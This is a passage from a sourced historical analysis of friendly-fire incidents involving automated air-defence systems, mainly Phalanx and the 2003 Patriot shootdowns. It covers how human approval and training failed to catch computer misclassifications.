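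Accounts differ about when this happened. The Pentagon's version places it during an attack early that morning, when the British destroyer Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm that afternoon, when another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The later time seems more likely, because The War Zone gives more detail about which ships were present, while the Pentagon compiled its account for a study of exposure to depleted uranium, in which the order of events mattered less. If so, the Jarrett's gun fired at a decoy launched in response to a false alarm.

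The Pentagon calls the firing a malfunction but doesn't name a faulty part. Chaff drifts with the wind, so the gun's speed test should have ruled it out, and something probably went wrong in the tracking. Nobody on the Jarrett picked the chaff as a target, but the crew did decide to leave the gun in automatic with a friendly ship nearby. In the morning attack, the Missouri's crew had switched their own four Phalanx guns to automatic, and none of them fired.

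On 4 June 1996, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for the ship. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer picked them up. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that a Japanese navy official had initially suggested a mechanical problem. In October, Japan's Defense Agency concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before contacting the plane to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake.

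The exercise partly tested how quickly the crew could respond. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, they were supposed to identify the jet first and then find and engage the target behind it. Some officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, but the Japanese official responsible for training said the tow cable was only 100 metres long. The mix-up is much easier to understand at 100 metres, but the weather was clear and the officer approved a shot without checking what the gun was aimed at. The approval step failed in much the same way as on the Vincennes, although here the crew knew that a friendly aircraft was nearby.

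### The Oerlikon accident

A South African accident on 12 October 2007 probably wasn't a case of a robot weapon choosing to kill, although people often cite it as one alongside these misfires. A twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north, on the first day these soldiers had trained with live ammunition. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament technicians had just repaired one of the guns. When that gun fired again, it swung 90 degrees to the left, towards the rest of the line. Reports of Lekota's statement put the burst at either an eighth of a second or two seconds, too short in either case for anyone to stop it.

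The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*, although early suspicion had fallen on the software. The broken part connected the hand drive's selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police investigation also ruled out software and human negligence.

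Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. From what he had heard, the crew had not fitted the end-stops, which physically stop a gun from turning outside a set arc and also cut its power. That could be true even if the board was right about the gearbox, because end-stops are meant to contain that kind of failure. On either explanation, the gun turned when it should not have and did not select the soldiers as targets. The same thing could happen to a gun with no computer.

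### Guns that were not ready

In two attacks, missiles hit ships that carried Phalanx but had not set their defences to fire. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate Stark with two Exocets as the ship patrolled the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The main source is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form under the Freedom of Information Act.

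At about 8:50 that evening the Phalanx operator left the control room to go to the toilet. A colleague had given him permission, but nobody told the officer in charge. At 9:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at about 9:05, and nobody noticed. It launched its first missile two minutes later. A lookout spotted the missile and shouted a warning, which reached the bridge but not the officer in charge. Both missiles hit at about 9:09, some 20 to 30 seconds apart, with the operator's seat still empty and the gun still in stand-by.

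Brindel gave reporters a different version three days after the attack. He said that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, and that he was in the command centre. Sharp's investigators found that nobody had even put the gun in manual, and that Brindel was in his cabin. In manual, the gun would have been searching for targets, but nobody was at the console to press the button.

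The Stark's crew had about four minutes after the aircraft turned, far longer than the few seconds a Phalanx operator usually has. They did not use that time because they did not expect an attack. Iraq was practically an ally of the United States, and its air force had flown 330 missions of this kind in the previous nine months, hitting 40 ships, none of them American warships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The officer in charge assumed that the Mirage would fly past, and his team were getting ready to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards. A year later the crew of the Vincennes, who had the Stark in mind, mistook an approaching aircraft for an attacker.

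Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, while the gun on this class of frigate sits near the stern, behind the superstructure, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear shot. The gun had also occasionally failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and leaving a gun off for weeks seems to make it less likely to work. The crew wrongly believed that they could fire it for training or calibration only in approved gunnery areas.

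On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired a missile from the shore that struck the stern of the Israeli corvette Hanit about ten miles off Lebanon, killing four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) identified the missile as a C-802 and reported that the ship carried a Phalanx and 64 Barak anti-missile missiles. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the navy's first inquiry found the ship's automatic interception system was off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and the navy did not know that Hezbollah had such missiles. Navy sources said that they would have turned the system on had they known. Brindel had also cited the risk to friendly aircraft as the reason for not using automatic mode.

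A later inquiry found that an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the strike without telling the commander, according to Ynet's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. This does not fit well with the first inquiry's account of a deliberate choice by the navy, though an officer who had not heard of a missile threat may have seen little harm in switching them off. Katz reported in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* that the electronics officer who had deactivated an anti-missile system stayed in the military. The commander received a reprimand and lost the right to a combat post in his next assignment. None of these reports on the inquiries identifies the system as Phalanx, so the Hanit case is evidence more about automatic defences in general than about this gun.

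The Stark and the Hanit both sailed with their defences partly off because the people in charge considered an attack unlikely. The presence of friendly aircraft made this look like the safer choice on the Hanit and, by Brindel's account of his normal practice, on the Stark. Because the gun can't tell a friend from an enemy, the choice was reasonable as long as the crew could tell when to change the setting. Neither crew could, even though the Stark's crew had a warning on their radar.

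### In combat

The US Army has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and deployed it to Iraq in the mid-2000s to protect bases. In some ways this is an easier job for an automatic gun, because a mortar bomb follows an arc that no aircraft would fly, but friendly helicopters use the same airspace. Rounds that miss can also fall on a city, so the land version fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air, instead of the solid tungsten rounds the gun fires at sea.

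One of the best-documented combat uses at sea took place on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen. A senior defence official confirmed that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At 300 metres a second, it would have hit the ship about six seconds later. This was the first use of Phalanx in the conflict, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Three weeks earlier, the British destroyer Diamond had used its guns against a Houthi drone.

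The official would not explain why the Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have been flying just above the waves, too low for the ship to detect until it was well inside the range of the ship's larger missiles. The crew may also have fired something else and missed. The official also did not say whether the gun was in automatic mode. Six seconds is enough time for an alert operator to press a button, so the timing alone doesn't prove that it was.

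Unlike the crews of the Stark and the Hanit, the Gravely's crew had good reason to expect an attack. American destroyers in the area were shooting down Houthi missiles and drones almost daily, so having the gun ready was an easy decision. Van Tol cautioned that the Houthi weapons did not appear very advanced, and that it remained to be seen how crews would cope with several at once.

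## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men on board. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the jet. Over the same weeks Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage.

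Unlike Phalanx, Patriot can query an aircraft's IFF transponder. It also has a longer range, so a crew may have a minute to decide instead of a few seconds. But in both shootdowns the crew's screen showed the aircraft as a missile, so the crew thought they were deciding whether to intercept a missile and had no reason to attempt radio contact.

### How Patriot labels a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and eight launchers, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from 2000. Two soldiers sit at consoles in the control station. The tactical control officer decides what each track is and whether to engage it, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missiles, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). Several batteries answer to a battalion command centre, where an officer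 called the tactical director coordinates them.

*Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) explains that the Patriot's computers classify each object and show the result on screen as a symbol. For a ballistic missile, they also estimate where it will land. The computers give an object a particular label if its flight falls within set limits, which are secret. Wide limits include more kinds of enemy missile, but also more friendly aircraft that happen to fly like one.

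Patriot crews can automate identification and firing separately. In a 1987 field manual, the U.S. Army described automatic and manual modes for identifying tracks, and automatic and semi-automatic modes for engaging them. A crew could therefore let the computer identify a track and still decide themselves whether to fire on it.

John Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic engagement mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave one go-ahead, and the computer controlled most of the battle from there. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley thinks its automatic mode, which he calls "mostly an all-or-none operating mode",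 gives operators too few chances to influence an engagement.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began to rely on it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first engaged ballistic missiles and they had much less time to act. Bertuccelli estimates 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify it, and another 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before the crew can fire. An Iraqi al Samoud missile took three or four minutes to reach its target, which gave a crew enough time. Against the shorter-range FROG-7, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, so a careful crew could run out of time.

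### Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (late on 22 March in the official record), a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* named the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

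The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions) coming straight at them. They sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed against such missiles.

The label came from criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending towards Ali Al Salem met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the fault that removed the proof that the aircraft was friendly also helped get it classified as a missile. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the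 encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement.

The Tornado's Mode 4 IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft didn't log a fault. The jet's transponder may have worked at take-off and failed later. Alternatively, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) suggests that the unit may not have queried the jet or noticed that it didn't reply. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, and after one of those, Main and Williams would have had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

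Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy, in an MIT master's thesis, describes the codes as a missing double-check. They may not have mattered that night, because they would have helped only if Mode 4 had failed by itself. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

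The battery probably lacked the codes because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It had no data link to its battalion headquarters and could speak to it only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy argues that the voice relay was too slow to identify the aircraft in the minute they had. But the battalion had not used the relay beforehand to read out narrower criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

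The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An anti-radiation missile keeps coming at the radar, while an aircraft on its way to land eventually levels off or turns, so waiting would have given the crew more information. They could not be sure of that at the time, and if the missile had been real, waiting too long might have killed them. Their training had given them little practice in weighing the two risks. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised on generic threats more than on spotting false alarms.

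It is less clear whether a person fired the missile or the battery fired it automatically. The board wrote that the crew launched it, but Bertuccelli noted that the two shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic mode, and Hawley blames both on the Army's reliance on that mode. Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". The board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, but it meant a battery working without proper links to its headquarters, not one that fires by itself.

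The accounts may be compatible. Hawley mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set automatic firing for one class of target and not for others. A battery in that mode might still have needed the crew's approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile. Or automatic mode may have covered both, and the board may have used "launched" loosely for a crew that let the system fire. Approval seems more likely because it better fits the board's remark about delay. A crew in automatic mode would have had to intervene to stop the shot. But none of these accounts gives the battery's setting.

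US Central Command blamed the failure of Tornado ZG710's transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found that the rules themselves had contributed to the shootdown. It also criticised the planning of air routes. The Tornado had kept to the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners who set them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

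### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, according to Hawley, and had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, firing again required the crew's approval rather than just the absence of a veto, but this safeguard failed within ten days.

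Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission near Karbala, south of Baghdad. He had recently emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". One battery reported his jet as an incoming missile, and the battalion command centre marked it as one. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Central Command's investigators found that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same real missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The second battery launched two missiles. White's father later told reporters that his son saw the flashes and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than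 ten seconds.

Reports differ on what the command centre ordered. The Post reported that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators' summary, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and the two missiles then launched. The investigators added that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but did not explain how.

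According to Hawley's reconstruction, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director did not know or had forgotten under pressure, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew about the incidents. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battery earlier in the war, had already given a similar version in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Citing unnamed Army sources, he wrote that the order "cocked the gun" and started an automated launch. His story is not reliable on every point. He gives the Tornado's label as a cruise missile in one passage and a ballistic missile in another, and the British board found that it was neither. But both accounts agree with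 the quoted summary that the fatal order concerned the launchers' status. Only Hawley describes what the tactical director meant and had forgotten.

According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Read literally, that describes semi-automatic mode and contradicts Hawley's better-supported account of an automatic launch. It could also be a loose description of the order to ready the launchers, which in Hawley's account was the last human act before the launch.

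If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the tactical director did not realise that the order they gave was an approval to fire. The order released two missiles, but in semi-automatic mode it would only have made the launchers ready. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, knew what the firing key was for when he turned it.

It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command said the crews mistook White's jet for a missile, but its summary did not explain how. Hawley says there was nothing where the track appeared. By his account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and the battery fired PAC-3s at it. A PAC-3 has to hit its target directly and uses its own seeker near the end of its flight. Hawley says the seeker picked up the F/A-18 while searching for the supposed ballistic missile.

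Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that batteries close to one another might have picked up each other's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft nearby. The Army's history of the campaign also mentions interference as a possible cause, according to the Arms Control Association. Postol said that two of the missiles fired at friendly aircraft had made large course corrections to reach them. If those included the missiles that hit White's jet, the false-track explanation becomes more likely, because missiles fired at a mislabelled jet would have been heading towards it from the start.

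The difference between a mislabelled jet and a false track matters because it determines whether a check would have saved White. Riggs says operators could have called up data showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles had launched before anyone did. That check would quickly have exposed a mislabelled jet, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed and passed the check. Interference could also explain why two batteries agreed, in which case their agreement was much weaker evidence than the crews thought.

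False tracks were a known problem. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait follow an apparent ballistic missile on their screens until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did not share that experience with units in Kuwait, according to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes. Riggs's sources said the track on 2 April looked more convincing than the earlier ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery tracking it.

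Riggs's sources also described crews who held their fire. On the night White died, the display at a battery about 100 miles farther south began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers were ordered to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther back. The next day, the battery that had shot down White had 15 missile tracks on its screens at once and no contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can check these accounts against a recording.

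Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that investigators had found that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not destroying the missiles in flight. These accounts can both be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. Judging by the account of White's father, the director had about ten seconds to destroy the missiles and believed they were heading toward a real threat. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias, which seems right.

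### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

In the third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi missile site and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The battery's radar, about 30 miles south of Najaf, had "apparently 'locked on'" to the F-16, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003). The missile destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody. Riggs was there and thought the Iraqis were firing mortars, according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database. Bertuccelli dates the attack to 25 March, but 24 March is more likely because the Post put it a day after the Tornado shootdown.

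The Post suggested that the pilot's response might have saved the F-16. It could have done so only if the battery was about to fire, and there is little evidence that it was. A Patriot radar routinely illuminates the aircraft it tracks, so a cockpit warning of a lock-on did not prove that a launch was coming. The pilot also could not tell from the warning whose radar it was.

The crew that fired at the Tornado had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile heading for their battery. In this incident, a real anti-radiation missile was heading for a battery, but none of the reports mentions its crew trying to shoot it down.

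### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, studied Patriot's performance for ten months. Its full report is classified, but the published summary attributes the friendly-fire incidents to shortfalls in identification, communication and how Patriot itself worked.

The task force found that Mode 4 of the IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. They recommended repairing it and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. These changes would have addressed the Tornado's problem more directly than White's. If the Patriot crews involved in White's shootdown were looking at a false track, no aircraft was at that position to answer an IFF query.

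They also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share and match their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado had been. Better links would probably have helped that crew, but on 2 April the batteries were in contact with their command centre and reinforced one another's mistake through it. Connecting more sensors helps only if some of them can catch the others' errors.

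The remaining shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Its procedures were "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, batteries engaged only nine missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

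At that ratio, even a very low error rate can produce a high proportion of wrong shots. If $N$ is the number of friendly sorties, $f$ the chance that a sortie ends in a wrong shot, and $M$ the number of enemy missiles engaged, then the share of engagements directed at friends is:

$$\text{share}=\frac{fN}{fN+M}$$

With two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties, $f$ is about 0.005%, or one in 20,500, so Patriot was extremely accurate by that measure. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

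| Case | Wrong shots per sortie | Missiles engaged | Wrong shots | Share of engagements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 0.005% | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Same error rate, heavy missile attack | 0.005% | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Twenty times the error rate | 0.1% | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| Error rate needed for 1% | 0.0002% | 9 | 0.09 | 1% |

Only the first row describes what happened. The second puts the same system, with the same faults, in the kind of war the Army had prepared it for, where trusting the software would look sensible. To bring the share down to 1% in the 2003 war, Patriot would have needed an error rate about 22 times lower, or one wrong shot in roughly 450,000 sorties.

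These figures are rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The task force thought batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation far lower than 0.005%. The 18% is based on two shootdowns, and its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 52%.

The 0.005% also covers only wrong shots and leaves out wrong labels that did not lead to a launch. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If he was right, the software made far more mistakes than the two shootdowns suggest, and most did not lead to a launch, in at least some cases because a crew chose not to fire. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had also shown misclassification, but the findings did not reach operators' training.

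The combined figure also hides a difference between the two labels. Nine of the ten tracks engaged as ballistic missiles were correctly identified. The only track that an American Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case can't establish a rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was likely to fire.

The record against ballistic missiles was good. The task force counted eight of the nine engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The Army had weaker evidence for its claims after the 1991 war, which congressional investigators later cut to no more than four of 47 Scuds. The missiles in 2003 were easier targets because they were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight. Crews had heard warnings of chemical warheads, and Army commanders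 credited the first interception, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Given these stakes, a crew could reasonably fire at a track classified as a ballistic missile even if there was a one in ten chance that the classification was wrong.

The Army's history lists at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles fired by Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association, and Patriot engaged nine of them. Of the other 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The history gives no official explanation for the remaining nine, though a Central Command spokeswoman said that crews had let six missiles go because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles, which fly low, can manoeuvre and are easy to confuse with aircraft. Rules that made crews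 slower to fire at anything that might be an aircraft would probably have saved the Tornado, but would also have made it easier for a cruise missile to get through.

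## Patriot crews and rules since 2003

After the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns, the US military stopped letting Patriot crews decide when to fire, added a control that blocks automatic launches, and began training crews on false alarms. Pentagon testers still judged the training inadequate in 2017. Since then, people have suspected ground-based defences of destroying friendly jets in the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf, but the evidence is much weaker than it was in 2003.

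### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, sent an email asking how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached John Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, and Vane then asked the laboratory for a study. Boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the shootdowns, so Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached the point where the shootdowns were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable".

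Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and work. They briefed Vane in October. A case study can suggest causes but can't measure how much each one contributed. Vane had also told the team at the start that he saw a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley had expected trouble for 12 years, so both men largely found what they expected. The Army's own board had criticised the training on similar grounds, but that is only partly independent support because the team had read its reports. The Defense Science Board's call for more human control, a month after the briefing, is probably better evidence.

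The team traced the problem to Patriot's designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. The crew's most important remaining task was catching the computer's mistakes in labelling tracks. Developers knew that the labels were sometimes wrong and assumed that operators would compensate, but Hawley writes that nobody tested this assumption.

Training made crews less likely to catch the computer's mistakes. They learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating fixed sequences until they could do them quickly. The Army's board called these "rote drills". Evaluators also graded crews on the drills, so a crew could look ready for combat without having shown that it could tell when the computer was wrong. Commanders encouraged crews to trust the system without question, an attitude that Hawley traces to Patriot's apparent success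 against Scuds in 1991.

Many crews were also new to the job. According to Hawley, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. He later described constant turnover in Patriot units in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Two wars caused some of this turnover, and so did the Army's ordinary personnel system, which moved soldiers on before they had mastered the work.

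*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long it took to qualify for several similar jobs.

| Job | Shortest time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer who decides whether to engage | About 8 months |
| US Patriot assistant who fires the missiles | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in the deciding role | 31 months |
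| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 months |

The American figures are estimates from people who knew the system. More than half of the assistant's classroom course covered maintenance. An Israeli officer first had to qualify as an assistant, and anyone who failed one of the periodic exams came off alert duty automatically. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis had found the right length for training. The table shows how little time American crews had to learn more than the drills, but it doesn't show that longer training led to fewer mistakes.

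The team put little blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. In public, the Army emphasised the interceptions. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, issued in December 2004, said the system had succeeded in protecting troops against ballistic missiles. This was true, but it did not answer Vane's question.

### When approval adds nothing

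Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. A little arithmetic shows what this means. Suppose the computer labels friendly aircraft as missiles $E$ times, and the crew catch a fraction $c$ of these errors before it is too late. Then:

$$\text{wrong shots}=E(1-c)$$

$c$ is the share of wrong labels that the crew catch, either by refusing approval in semi-automatic mode or by vetoing the shot in time in automatic mode. If the crew can't tell a wrong label from a right one and have learned to trust the computer, $c$ is close to zero in both modes, and 100 wrong labels lead to about 100 wrong shots. If they catch 95 of the 100, they fire five wrong shots. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode helps only if the crew use the approval step to check the label.

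The claim is too strong if taken literally. A poorly trained crew may freeze instead of agreeing with the computer, and if the battery needs approval to fire, a real missile then gets through. By Riggs's account, some crews in April 2003 also held their fire against tracks labelled as missiles, although their training was presumably much the same as that of the crew that killed Lieutenant White. One crew had more time, and another had stopped trusting the system after the shootdown, so time and recent experience matter as well as training.

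Hawley is also sceptical of the requirement that American air defences operate under "positive human control", a term he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body" at the console. He doubts that better training would fully solve this, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably. This is in tension with his calls for more training, though he seems to think that training helps but can never make the crew a dependable check.

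He objects to using automatic mode without regard for what else is in the sky, but he does not want to get rid of it. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot, and an operator who distrusts the computer too much can also lose the battle.

Hawley says he gave the Army much the same warning in 1992. While he was working on a project for the air defence centre, research on automation convinced him that relying on automatic mode would end badly. He told the people who developed the system and its training, without effect, and wrote an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

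It is hard to check how specific the prediction was, because the paper became public only in 2005, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), *The Human Side of Automation*, and by then it included the 2003 war and research that did not exist in 1992. The closest text from the time is Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a report on work he did between October 1992 and September 1993. In it, Hawley named Patriot as a system that turns operators into monitors. He warned that monitors can lose track of the situation, react slowly to abnormal events and forget skills they no longer use, and that these problems become most apparent in critical moments. He therefore identified the general danger about a decade before the 2003 war. He also called automation essential because there was too little time for anything else, and acknowledged that nobody knew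 how to keep operators properly involved without giving up some of automation's benefits.

### Who may fire

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, made the quickest reform. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

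A controller who could see where friendly aircraft were might well have recognised the Tornado, if the question had reached him in time over the battery's slow voice relay. The rule might have helped less on 2 April if the track was false, because the controller would have needed another sensor to show there was no missile.

Crews facing a ballistic missile often don't have time to get permission to fire. Bertuccelli's estimates imply that a crew needs 50 to 100 seconds to detect a launch, verify it and prepare to fire. A FROG-7 gave the crew about 90 seconds in total, so they would have at most 40 seconds to get permission, and at worst the first steps alone would take 10 seconds too long. An al Samoud, which flies for three or four minutes, leaves 80 to 190 seconds for permission. A crew can save some time by calling while they are still verifying the launch, but only if the controller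 is ready to answer.

Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Nobody learned how much harm this would have done in Iraq, because no more ballistic missiles came within Patriot's range.

The Army also added a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe to replace the wartime practice of putting launchers on standby. It keeps the launchers from firing until an operator explicitly consents to engage a track. Armed Forces Journal describes it as having the same effect as standby "but without the downside". If the batteries had used it on 2 April, the tactical director could probably have ordered the launchers to ready without firing anything. Weapon Safe would have done less to save the Tornado, because it only ensures that an operator means to fire, and by the British board's account the Patriot crew fired deliberately at what they took to be a missile. The crew of the Vincennes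 also fired deliberately.

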